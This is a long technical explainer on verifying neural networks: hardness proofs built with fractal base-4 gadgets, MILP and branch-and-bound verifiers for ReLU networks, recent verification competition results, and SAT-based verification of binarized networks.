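The construction uses the base-4 digits 1 and 3, which leave a gap between numbers with different first digits. Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A continuous network can therefore read the first digit of x by outputting 1 up to ½, 8x − 3 between ½ and ¾, and 3 from there on. Subtracting this output from 4x removes the first digit and shifts the others forward, so 7/16 becomes 7/4 − 1 = ¾. Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work, because the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a continuous network can't reproduce the jump. The digits 0 and 2 would also leave a gap, but the construction uses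 0 to indicate a missing digit.

### Checking a formula with three neurons per layer

The network for valid encodings keeps only two numbers, the encoding x and a flag p that records which clauses are false. Two neurons compute the current operation while a third passes the other number forward.

For each clause, the network first replaces the flag p with ¾ + p/4, which puts a 3 in front of p's base-4 digits. It then reads the digits of x one at a time, moving each digit to the end after reading it. At the first true literal in the clause, the network subtracts ¾ from p, which turns the leading 3 into a 0. After n readings, x is back in its original form for the next clause.

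The paper's example is the formula (y₁ or not y₂) and (not y₁ or y₂), with y₁ true and y₂ false.

| Step | x | p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7/16 | 0 |
| Begin the first clause | 7/16 | ¾ |
| Read y₁, which makes the clause true | 13/16 | 0 |
| Read y₂ | 7/16 | 0 |
| Begin the second clause | 7/16 | ¾ |
| Read y₁ | 13/16 | ¾ |
| Read y₂ | 7/16 | ¾ |

The final flag is ¾, or 0.30 in base 4, where the 3 means that the second clause is false. With the clauses in the opposite order, the flag would be 3/16, or 0.03 in base 4. The flag is 0 exactly when every clause is true, so the network outputs 0 for some encoding exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

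### The fractal gadget

If any real number from 0 to 1 can be an input, the network also has to recognise encodings. There are 2ⁿ of them, so it can't afford a separate test for each one. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* instead repeats one small map n times, checking one digit each time. The ideal map is

- F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least ¼ but below ½,
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if x is between ¾ and 1,
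- F(x) = 1 for every other x.

If the first digit is 1 or 3, F removes it. Otherwise F gives 1, which further applications leave unchanged because F(1) = 1. For n = 2, F takes the encoding 7/16 to ¾ and then to 0, but it takes ½, whose first digit is 2, to 1. After n applications, the result is 0 for the 2ⁿ encodings and no other inputs.

The name comes from the pattern these encodings form. Adding a digit replaces each encoding with two longer ones, in the same arrangement at a quarter of the scale. The same map can therefore check every level, and the gadget needs only n copies of it, each two neurons wide.

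A ReLU network can't compute F, because F jumps from 1 to 0 at ¼ and at ¾. The continuous version, F_ε, instead falls steeply from 1 to 0 between ¼ − ε and ¼ and between ¾ − ε and ¾, and agrees with F everywhere else. Applying F_ε n times to any encoding still gives 0.

### False zeros and the filter

As F_ε falls from 1 to 0, it passes through ¾ and ¼, and the next application maps both values to 0. This creates false zeros, which are inputs that pass the test without being encodings. With ε = 0.05 and n = 2, the false zeros are 0.2125, 0.2375, 0.7125 and 0.7375, as many as there are encodings. The share of false zeros grows quickly with n, because F_ε takes every value between 0 and 1 at four points, which gives 2 · 4ⁿ⁻¹ zeros in total. For 20 variables, there are about 550 billion zeros, of which only about a million are encodings.

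False zeros could make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable. One example is the formula (not y₁) and (y₁), in a network with two variables, with an input just below ¾. In base 4, ¾ is 0.30, so its second digit is missing. The digit reader outputs 1 for a missing digit, so the network reads 3 and then 1 for the first clause. It also moves what it has read to the end of x, and after two readings x is close to 0.01, so it reads 1 and 1 for the second clause. In effect, y₁ is false in the first clause and true in the second, so both clauses appear true.

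The false zeros all lie close to encodings with at most n digits, so the construction can be repaired with a filter that runs before any clauses are checked. The filter reads n digits from x and writes them into a new number, with a 1 for each missing digit. For example, it turns ¼, which is 0.1 in base 4, into 0.11. All the clauses are then checked against the same assignment.

The filter's repair isn't always exact. With ε = 0.05, it turns the false zero 0.2375 into exactly 5/16. But 0.7375 lies on the digit reader's ramp, so the reader outputs 2.9 instead of 3. The filter then produces 0.7875 instead of the nearby encoding, 13/16 (0.8125).

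### Why ε must be so small

Later layers magnify such errors. Each time the network reads a digit, it can multiply the error in x by 4, and it reads n digits for each of the m clauses. The construction therefore uses

ε = 1/4^(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

For eight clauses on three variables, this is 1/4¹²⁸, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. The number takes only about 256 binary digits to write, so a computer can still construct the network quickly.

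The m² comes from a counter that follows the clause checks and adds up the 3s in the flag. The paper's counter has a very steep ramp because it can also distinguish 0 from 1. The flag contains only 0s and 3s, so a gentler ramp would work and reduce m² to roughly m. The repeated readings would still require ε to be exponentially small.

The counter is necessary because a single false clause can leave the flag as low as 3/4ᵐ. The counter turns the flag into the number of false clauses, and the network outputs this number plus the fractal gadget's result. A fourth neuron in each layer carries the gadget's result past the filter and the clause checks.

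If the formula is satisfiable, the encoding of a satisfying assignment gives an output of 0. If it is unsatisfiable, the output is at least ½ for every input, for one of three reasons:

- The gadget's result is already at least ½.
- The first n digits of x are all 1 or 3, so the filter produces an exact encoding and the counter finds at least one false clause.
- The input is very close to an encoding with at most n digits. The filter then produces a number so close to a full encoding that the count is off by at most 1/16, which leaves at least 15/16.

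The gap is between the lowest output for a satisfiable formula and the lowest output for an unsatisfiable one. For a satisfiable formula, the output still takes every value between 0 and 1, since the network is continuous.

This gap also implies that checking local robustness is coNP-complete, even with one input and four neurons per layer. The proof uses a classifier that answers A if the output is below ¼ and B otherwise. At the input ½, the fractal gadget gives 1, so the classifier answers B. The ball of radius ½ around this input is the whole range from 0 to 1, and the classifier is robust there exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The result holds for every Lₚ norm because they all measure the same distance when there is only one input.

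### Counting and approximation

Because the counter gives the exact number of false clauses at every encoding, the width-3 network also transfers other problems about formulas to verification. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that for inputs restricted to encodings:

- deciding whether every output is at least 1 is coNP-complete;
- counting the encodings with output 0 is as hard as counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete;
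- deciding whether more than half of the encodings give 0 is PP-complete, PP being the class of such majority problems;
- estimating the lowest output with an error of at most (1/16 − η)m is NP-hard for every small η above 0, by Håstad's theorem.

The proof of the majority result has a gap. It assumes that deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula is PP-complete even if every clause has three literals, but Akmal and Williams proved in 2021 that this version is solvable in polynomial time. The theorem still holds because the majority problem is PP-complete when clauses can have any length. The proof's clause checker handles such clauses because it reads every variable.

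At width 4, the coNP result extends to all real inputs from 0 to 1, with ½ in place of 1. The approximation result also extends to these inputs if the network multiplies the fractal gadget's output by m. An input that the gadget rejects then incurs a penalty of at least m/2, which is more than the one-eighth of the clauses required for Håstad's theorem.

The counting and majority results don't extend in this way, because several inputs can represent the same assignment. With two variables and ε = 0.05, the filter turns 0.2125 and 0.2375 into 5/16, the encoding of (true, true). If that assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 at all three points, so the number of zeros no longer equals the number of satisfying assignments. A filter that never mapped two inputs to the same value would solve this problem, but nobody has found one.

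### Widths 1, 2 and 3

Verification is easy at width 1. Each layer then computes ReLU(ax + b) for a single number x. This function is monotonic, and so is a chain of such layers, so the inputs with output 0 form a single interval, which a computer can find quickly. Such a network can't test for binary values, because a binary test outputs 0 at 0 and 1 but not between them.

| Width | Only valid encodings | All inputs from 0 to 1 |
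|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* conjectures that verification is NP-hard at width 2. For real inputs at width 3, the difficulty is storing the fractal gadget's result while the network checks the clauses. Putting the result in the flag at the start would save a neuron, but the construction would then fail for some inputs just below an encoding that ends in 3, where the digit reader is still on its ramp.

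## How do exact verifiers represent the on/off choices of ReLUs?

A complete verifier could list every combination of active and inactive neurons and solve one linear program for each, but 50 undecided neurons allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Practical verifiers instead encode each choice as a 0/1 variable in a single mixed-integer program, or fix the choices one at a time and discard whole groups of combinations early.

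### One 0/1 variable per undecided ReLU

Let x be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that x stays between l and u for every input in the perturbation ball. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, so y = x. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive, so y = 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such neurons stable. An unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, gets a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

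- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

If z is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ x − l, which holds anyway because x is never below l. If z is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which also holds because x is never above u. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, with z = 1 for active and z = 0 for inactive. At x = 0, z can take either value, and both give y = 0.

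The weights, the L∞ ball and the unwanted output add only linear constraints. The query becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that has a solution exactly when some input in the ball produces the unwanted output.

This is called a big-M encoding, because l and u serve as constants large enough to switch a constraint off. Sälzer and Lange note that suitable constants are guaranteed to exist only if the query limits every input, as a perturbation ball does. The constants must also be true bounds on x. If x could reach 5 but the encoding used u = 3, the constraints would exclude some valid inputs, and the verifier could miss an adversarial example among them.

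### When z can be a fraction

MILP solvers begin with the relaxation, in which z can take any value from 0 to 1. For l = −1 and u = 3, the last two constraints are y ≤ 3z and y ≤ x + 1 − z. The first limit rises with z and the second falls, so y can be highest where they meet, at z = (x + 1)/4. This gives

y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4.

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, this limits (x, y) to the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). At x = 0 the relaxed output can reach 0.75, although the true output is 0.

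For other bounds, the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), and the error is largest at x = 0.

| l | u | Highest relaxed output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| −10 | 10 | 5 |

All valid bounds give the same answer once z has to be 0 or 1. But looser bounds make the triangle larger, so the relaxation proves less and the solver has to search longer.

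### Tighter bounds remove variables

The small network from the beginning has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(d − 6), h₂ = ReLU(d − 7) and h₃ = ReLU(d − 8), with d = 100(x₁ − x₂). In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 0), d runs from −20 to 20, so all three neurons are unstable. With a radius of 0.03, d is at most 6, so all three are inactive. The MILP then needs no 0/1 variables and becomes a linear program.

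In deeper layers, the bounds also depend on how the verifier computes them. Suppose another neuron receives h₁ − h₂, and d runs from 8 to 12, as in the earlier example of a loose bound. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ (2 to 6) and h₂ (1 to 5) separately and bounds their difference between −3 and 5, so the new neuron appears unstable. If the verifier instead solves a linear program that includes h₁ = d − 6 and h₂ = d − 7, it finds that the difference is always 1, so the neuron is active and needs no binary variable.

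Because linear programs take longer than interval arithmetic, Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons whose state is still undecided. They tested this and two other features by removing one at a time, using an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1.

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean number of search nodes |
|---|---|---|
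| All features | 3.52 s | 1.91 |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.77 s | 1.91 |
| Bounds for all possible images, not just the ball | 57.96 s | 650 |
| The larger of −l and u in place of both | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The third time excludes about an hour spent computing bounds that the verifier could reuse for every image. In the last version, computing the bounds took 4,465 of the 4,598 seconds. Three of the four earlier MILP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used a single constant in this way.

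### Fixing one neuron at a time

Branch and bound uses relaxations to find the exact answer. If a relaxation is too loose to settle the query, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and another where it is inactive. It then computes new bounds and a new relaxation for each case.

For example, the small network's output, y = 0.5 − h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃, cannot fall to −1 or below in the ball of radius 0.1, because its true minimum there is −0.5. Interval arithmetic proves only that y ≥ −25.5, and the triangle relaxation only that y ≥ −17.05, so neither bound rules out y ≤ −1. Splitting on h₁ and then on h₂ gives a proof.

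| Fixed neurons | Range of d | Lowest relaxed y |
|---|---|---|
| none | −20 to 20 | −17.05 |
| h₁ inactive | −20 to 6 | 0.5 |
| h₁ active | 6 to 20 | −1.36 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | 6 to 7 | −0.5 |
| h₁ and h₂ active | 7 to 20 | −0.5 |

The second row needs no further splitting because its bound is already above −1. The last two rows together cover the third, and their bounds are also above −1, so the proof is complete. It did not need to fix h₃, whereas a full list would contain all eight on/off combinations. Fixing a neuron helps by removing its triangle and narrowing the ranges of the other neurons.

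The number of splits needed also depends on their order. If the verifier starts with h₂, the lowest relaxed value is −0.5 in both halves, and one split is enough. The standard algorithm, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents it, therefore has two replaceable parts, an approximate verifier and a rule for choosing the next ReLU.

The first relaxation is enough to settle the robustness query, which is whether y can fall to 0 or below. Its lowest point is at d = 7, where the actual network classifies the input as B.

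The search always ends, because once every neuron in a part is fixed, that part is an ordinary linear program with no error. The search tree can still become enormous, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to slow the tree's growth.

### The MILP experiments of 2017

Tjeng and colleagues used their encoding to measure robustness on the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images, with up to 1,200 seconds of solving time per image on eight processor cores. These are their results for ε = 0.1:

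| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s | 97.26% | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional, linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 95.62% | 0% |
| Small convolutional, attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s | 92.79% | 3.00% |
| Two layers of 200, attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 90.26% | 0% |
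| One layer of 500, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s | 69.19% | 16.45% |

The "Certified" column gives the certified accuracy. Training with a "bound" means training the network to keep a provable limit on its worst-case loss low. The other networks were trained on images altered by an attack.

The number of unstable ReLUs predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does. The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but the one trained on attacked images has more than four times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long. The network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest, and its bounds also never ruled out any wrong classes in advance. For the fastest network, the bounds ruled out between six and seven wrong classes on average.

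The largest network, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs, had 107,496 ReLUs. With ε = 8/255, the verifier took an average of 15.2 seconds per image and left 0.31% of the images undecided. It certified only 22.40% of them, mostly because the network misclassified 72.93% without any perturbation.

On small networks, the MILP verifier found the distance to the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. For a small convolutional MNIST network tested at ε = 0.4, a strong attack caused errors on 39.22% of the images, while the verifier showed that errors were possible on exactly 48.98%. At ε = 0.1, the attack came within 0.3 percentage points of the exact figure for the corresponding network. Attacks can therefore greatly overestimate robustness when ε is large, even though Marro and Lombardi found that they usually come close to the exact distance.

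### The limit of treating neurons separately

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU that considers only the neuron's own input x and output y. Many fast verifiers, including Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin, use this triangle or something looser for each neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how much such methods could gain from better algorithms. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the relaxed problem exactly, and concluded that a barrier prevents the whole family from giving tight results. The gap is in the relaxed problem itself, so better algorithms can't remove it.

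*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) offers one way past the barrier, which is to consider the individual signals that enter a neuron. For example, the neuron y = ReLU(a + b − 1) computes the logical AND of a and b when they are bits. If a and b can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the combined input a + b − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ (a + b)/2 and allows an output of ½ at a = 1, b = 0. The tightest relaxation in terms of a and b gives y ≤ a and y ≤ b, which allows only the correct output, 0, at that point.

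The tighter relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow with the number of inputs. Consider a neuron that adds up n signals between 0 and 1, subtracts n/2 and applies ReLU. If half of the signals are 1 and the rest are 0, its true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows values up to n/4. The tighter relaxation may need exponentially many constraints, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a linear-time method that finds a violated constraint whenever one exists, so a verifier can add constraints as needed. Their fast algorithm certified more images than the best possible method based on triangle relaxations.

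Constraints can also link several neurons. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ depend on the same d, so h₁ − h₂ is never above 1, and h₂ − h₃ is never below 0. The output can be written as

y = 0.5 − (h₁ − h₂) + (h₂ − h₃),

so these two facts prove that y ≥ −0.5 without any splits. The separate triangles gave −17.05 because they let h₁ and h₃ be large while h₂ was 0. The difficulty is finding useful constraints in a large network, since even the number of pairs of neurons is huge.

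Semidefinite relaxations also link neurons, by including products of pairs of signals in the relaxed problem. They take more computation than linear programs but can succeed where an exact search runs out of time. Raghunathan and colleagues had trained the network with 500 ReLUs using a semidefinite bound. On it, their verifier certified 372 images for which Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier timed out.

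### Branch and bound on graphics processors

A MILP solver usually solves a linear program for every part of its search. The leading neural network verifiers replace most of these programs with bound propagation, which runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). For each unstable neuron, the verifier keeps the upper side of the triangle and a single lower line, y ≥ αx, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, it replaces each neuron with one of its two lines until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear expression is easy to minimize over a box, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. α-CROWN, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to make the bound as tight as possible.

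Splits complicate this, because a condition such as d ≥ 7 cuts off part of the box. In the last row of the earlier table, h₁ and h₂ are active, and the upper line for h₃ gives

y ≥ d/13 − 1.04.

Over the range from −20 to 20, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −2.58. β-CROWN adds a term β(7 − d), with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive when d ≥ 7, so the new expression is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1/13, the two terms in d cancel, and the bound is −0.5 everywhere, as good as the linear program's.

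*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that this lets a GPU bound thousands of parts at once while adjusting α and β together. But stopping the adjustment early loosens the bounds, so the verifier may need more splits.

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the box of inputs instead of the neurons. The triangles shrink along with the boxes, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Splitting inputs works less well for images, because halving the range of one pixel among thousands barely changes the bounds.

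The other methods are still in use. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes. These are extra constraints, such as h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1, that remove false solutions of the relaxation but no real ones. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records a clause that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. In the small network, h₁ can't be inactive while h₂ is active, so the clause would be "h₁ active or h₂ inactive".

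### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The annual verification competition runs all verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. The same approach won in 2026. The table shows how many queries the leading verifiers solved in the main track.

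| Verifier | 2025 | 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,637 |

The main track grew from 16 sets of tasks to 24, so the two columns don't measure progress. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved about 94% of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One result was marked as incorrect.

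Vibecheck came second in its first year, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, MILP solving and branch and bound on a GPU.

Reluplex took days on some of the ACAS Xu queries and did not finish others. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. On two CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 queries in at most 100 seconds each.

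SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, helps show how much branch and bound contributes. It runs an attack, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the query. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On CIFAR-100 it found the same 33 counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties. The CIFAR-100 comparison exaggerates the difference because the task's designers had removed the images that basic bound propagation could certify.

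Another set of tasks, Relusplitter, makes verification harder without changing what a network computes, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. For example, if x lies between 1 and 3, a designer can replace the always-active ReLU(x) with

2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x).

The result is still x, but both new neurons are unstable. Two networks with identical outputs for every input in the ball can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify.

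The six certifiable image classifiers mentioned earlier remain difficult. The competition organisers chose 60 robustness queries on these networks, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 (27 proofs and 11 counterexamples), and Vibecheck solved 33. Kaulen and colleagues also report a new method in α,β-CROWN, Clip-and-Verify, that discards parts of a region already known to be safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. It cut the running time by more than half on networks that prove a controller stable.

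Ordinary users may see worse performance than the competition results suggest, because teams can tune their tools to each set of tasks. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs without such tuning. The organisers aim to reduce tuning in future competitions and, in the longer term, want verifiers to supply proofs of robustness that another program can check.

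## How are networks with binary neurons verified?

A verifier for a ReLU network adds 0/1 variables to describe signals that are real numbers. In a binarized network the signals are already binary, so a verifier can describe everything after the input in pure logic. It can then give the query to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues published the first exact translation of a binarized network into logic in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently developed another at about the same time.

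### A neuron that counts

A binarized neuron receives n signals that are each −1 or +1, multiplies each by a weight of −1 or +1, and adds up the results to get a total S. Most binarized networks then apply batch normalisation, which rescales S using its mean μ and standard deviation σ from training and two learned numbers, a scale α and a shift γ. The neuron outputs +1 if

α(S − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. If α is positive, this is the same as S ≥ μ − σγ/α, so batch normalisation only moves the threshold. S is always a whole number, so rounding the threshold up changes no output. If α is negative, the condition becomes S ≤ μ − σγ/α and the threshold rounds down. (As printed, Narodytska and colleagues' encoding changes the rounding in this case but forgets to flip the inequality.)

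For example, if a neuron has three inputs with weights +1, +1 and −1, and μ = 0.5, σ = 2, α = 0.5 and γ = −0.1, its threshold is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. S can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs +1 when S is 1 or 3.

This condition depends only on how many inputs have the same sign as their weights. Each matching input adds 1 to S and every other input subtracts 1, so if k of the n inputs match, S = k − (n − k) = 2k − n. In the example, S ≥ 0.9 means k ≥ 1.95, so at least two inputs must match. If we read +1 as true and −1 as false, the neuron outputs "true" exactly when at least two of the literals x₁, x₂ and "not x₃" are true.

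Every binarized neuron has the form "at least k of these literals are true". The final comparison between two classes has the same form, because when we subtract one class's score from the other's, the inputs with equal weights in both cancel and the rest form another count.

### From counts to clauses

A SAT solver normally accepts only clauses. If v is the output of the example neuron, six clauses describe it:

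- (not x₁ or not x₂ or v), (not x₁ or x₃ or v), (not x₂ or x₃ or v)
- (x₁ or x₂ or not v), (x₁ or not x₃ or not v), (x₂ or not x₃ or not v)

The first line makes v true whenever two of the literals are true, and the second makes v false whenever two of them are false.

Listing the combinations like this is impractical for larger neurons. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, which adds a variable for each statement of the form "at least j of the first i literals are true". The statement is true if at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and so is literal i. The table shows the counter for the example neuron at x₁ = true, x₂ = false and x₃ = false.

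| After reading | At least 1 true | At least 2 true |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (true) | true | false |
| x₂ (false) | true | false |
| not x₃ (true) | true | true |

The bottom right entry is the neuron's output. Each entry needs one variable and at most four clauses, so the neuron with 100 inputs now takes about 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses.

### Turning the perturbation ball into bits

The pixels of an image are not bits, so the encoding must also describe which bits the first layer can receive when the image changes. In the networks that Narodytska and colleagues tested, the first step compares each pixel with a threshold. If every brightness that the L∞ ball allows for a pixel is on the same side of the threshold, the pixel's bit is fixed. Otherwise, the solver can set it to either value.

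Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, keep more of the image by rounding each pixel to a multiple of a step size s. If the perturbation lets the rounded pixel take any level from a to b, they encode the level as a plus the sum of b − a bits. Different combinations of bits can give the same sum, so extra clauses require all the 1s to come first. With s = 1/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel can have 17 levels and needs 16 bits. The extra clauses reduce the number of allowed bit combinations from 65,536 to 17.

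The steps used in the experiments are much coarser. For CIFAR-10, s is 0.064, or about 16 brightness steps. A pixel of brightness 0.5 then has level 8, and a perturbation of up to 8/255 either leaves it there or moves it to level 7, so one bit describes it. For MNIST, s is 0.61, which leaves three levels per pixel. In both cases s is more than 2ε, so the range of values a perturbed pixel can take includes at most one boundary between levels, and no pixel needs more than one bit.

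### The experiments of 2018

Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 or 200 neurons on MNIST and two harder versions, one with rotated digits and one with photographs as backgrounds. The networks classified 95.7%, 71% and 70% of the test images correctly, respectively. The researchers used 200 correctly classified images from each dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per query. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

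Three methods were compared. One gave the counting conditions directly to an integer-programming solver, and another gave the clauses to a SAT solver. The third also used clauses but split the network after its first block. It searched for a perturbation and the bits the first block would produce from it, then checked whether the remaining layers could misclassify those bits. If they couldn't, it identified which bits were responsible and excluded every other pattern with the same values for those bits. The table shows how many of the 200 queries each method solved when pixels could change by one brightness step.

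| Images | Integer program | Clauses | Clauses, split network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| Rotated digits | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 143 | 191 | 191 |

On the images with photographic backgrounds, the split method proved robustness for 138 of the 200 images at one brightness step, 21 at three steps and 4 at five. These perturbations are tiny compared with the common MNIST setting of ε = 0.1, which allows about 25 steps.

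### A solver that counts

Jia and Rinard made verification much faster by changing both the solver and the networks. A modern SAT solver assigns a trial value to a variable, derives the consequences and, like NeuralSAT, learns a clause from each contradiction. Their solver, MiniSatCS, works the same way but handles counting conditions directly instead of translating them into clauses. For each condition, it keeps count of the literals known to be true or false, and uses the counts to infer a neuron's output from its inputs or its inputs from its output. In the example neuron, once x₁ and x₂ are true, v must be true. If v is false and x₁ is true, neither of the other two literals can be true, so x₂ must be false and x₃ true. On the networks they tested, MiniSatCS was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times as fast on average as solvers without this feature.

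The drawback is that the results are harder for other programs to check. SAT solvers can usually write out a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, but *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the standard proof format does not support these counting conditions. Without further work, users have to trust the solver when it reports that a network is robust.

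The change to the networks matters even more. A common method sets every weight below a certain size to 0, which removes the corresponding input from a neuron's count. Jia and Rinard found that this leaves a much larger share of nonzero weights in the convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across the image, than in the other layers. They instead give each weight a separate on/off switch and train the switches alongside the weights. For a small MNIST network with ε = 0.1, the old method removed 81% of all weights and the new one removed 84%, with almost the same accuracy. But in the first convolutional layer, the old method removed 16% of the weights and the new one removed 91%, and the mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

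To verify larger networks, Jia and Rinard also add a penalty during training. Any counting condition can be rewritten as "at most b of these literals are true", and the penalty discourages large values of b. If b is small, a few true literals settle the output, whereas if b is close to half the number of inputs, the solver may have to determine the values of most literals first. On a large MNIST network trained for ε = 0.3, the penalty reduced the average b from 148 to 2.7. Without the penalty, 65% of the test queries hit the one-hour time limit. With it, the mean solving time was 0.005 seconds, but accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%.

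### Training through a jump

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in each weight. The sign function is flat except for a jump at 0, so its derivative is 0 everywhere else, and the gradient would vanish at the first binarized neuron it reached.

Straight-through estimation avoids this problem by computing the gradient as if each neuron passed its input through unchanged, although the network still applies the sign function when it computes an output. The training program handles weights the same way, storing a real number for each one while the network uses only its sign. Small updates to the stored number accumulate until its sign changes. For example, a stored value of 0.02 acts as +1, but after three updates of −0.01 it acts as −1.

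The gradient obtained this way is only a substitute for the real one, which causes trouble in robust training. The usual method attacks each training image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the error, and then trains on the result. A misleading gradient weakens the attack as well as the training. Jia and Rinard compared ways of scaling the gradient at each neuron according to the size r of its input. Their results are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

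| Gradient multiplied by | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if r is between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| 1 − tanh²(r) | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| 1 − tanh²(ar), with a chosen afresh in each pass to make the attack strongest | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| The same, with extra adversarial examples found by the verifier | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

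In the first row, more than half of the images that appeared robust under PGD had adversarial examples that only the exact verifier revealed. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a binarized network than for a ReLU network, where the attack can use the true gradient.

### Speed and accuracy

Jia and Rinard compared their results with those published by Xiao and colleagues, who had trained ReLU networks of the same design to have few unstable neurons. The figures below are for the larger of two designs, with solving time limited to 120 seconds per image.

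| Dataset and ε | Neurons | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | binary | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0% | 0.11 s |
| | ReLU | 98.95% | 95.6% | 0% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | binary | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0% | 0.12 s |
| | ReLU | 97.54% | 59.6% | 24.1% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | binary | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0% | 0.18 s |
| | ReLU | 61.41% | 41.4% | 9.6% | 366 s |
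| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | binary | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0% | 0.18 s |
| | ReLU | 42.81% | 19.8% | 5.4% | 422 s |

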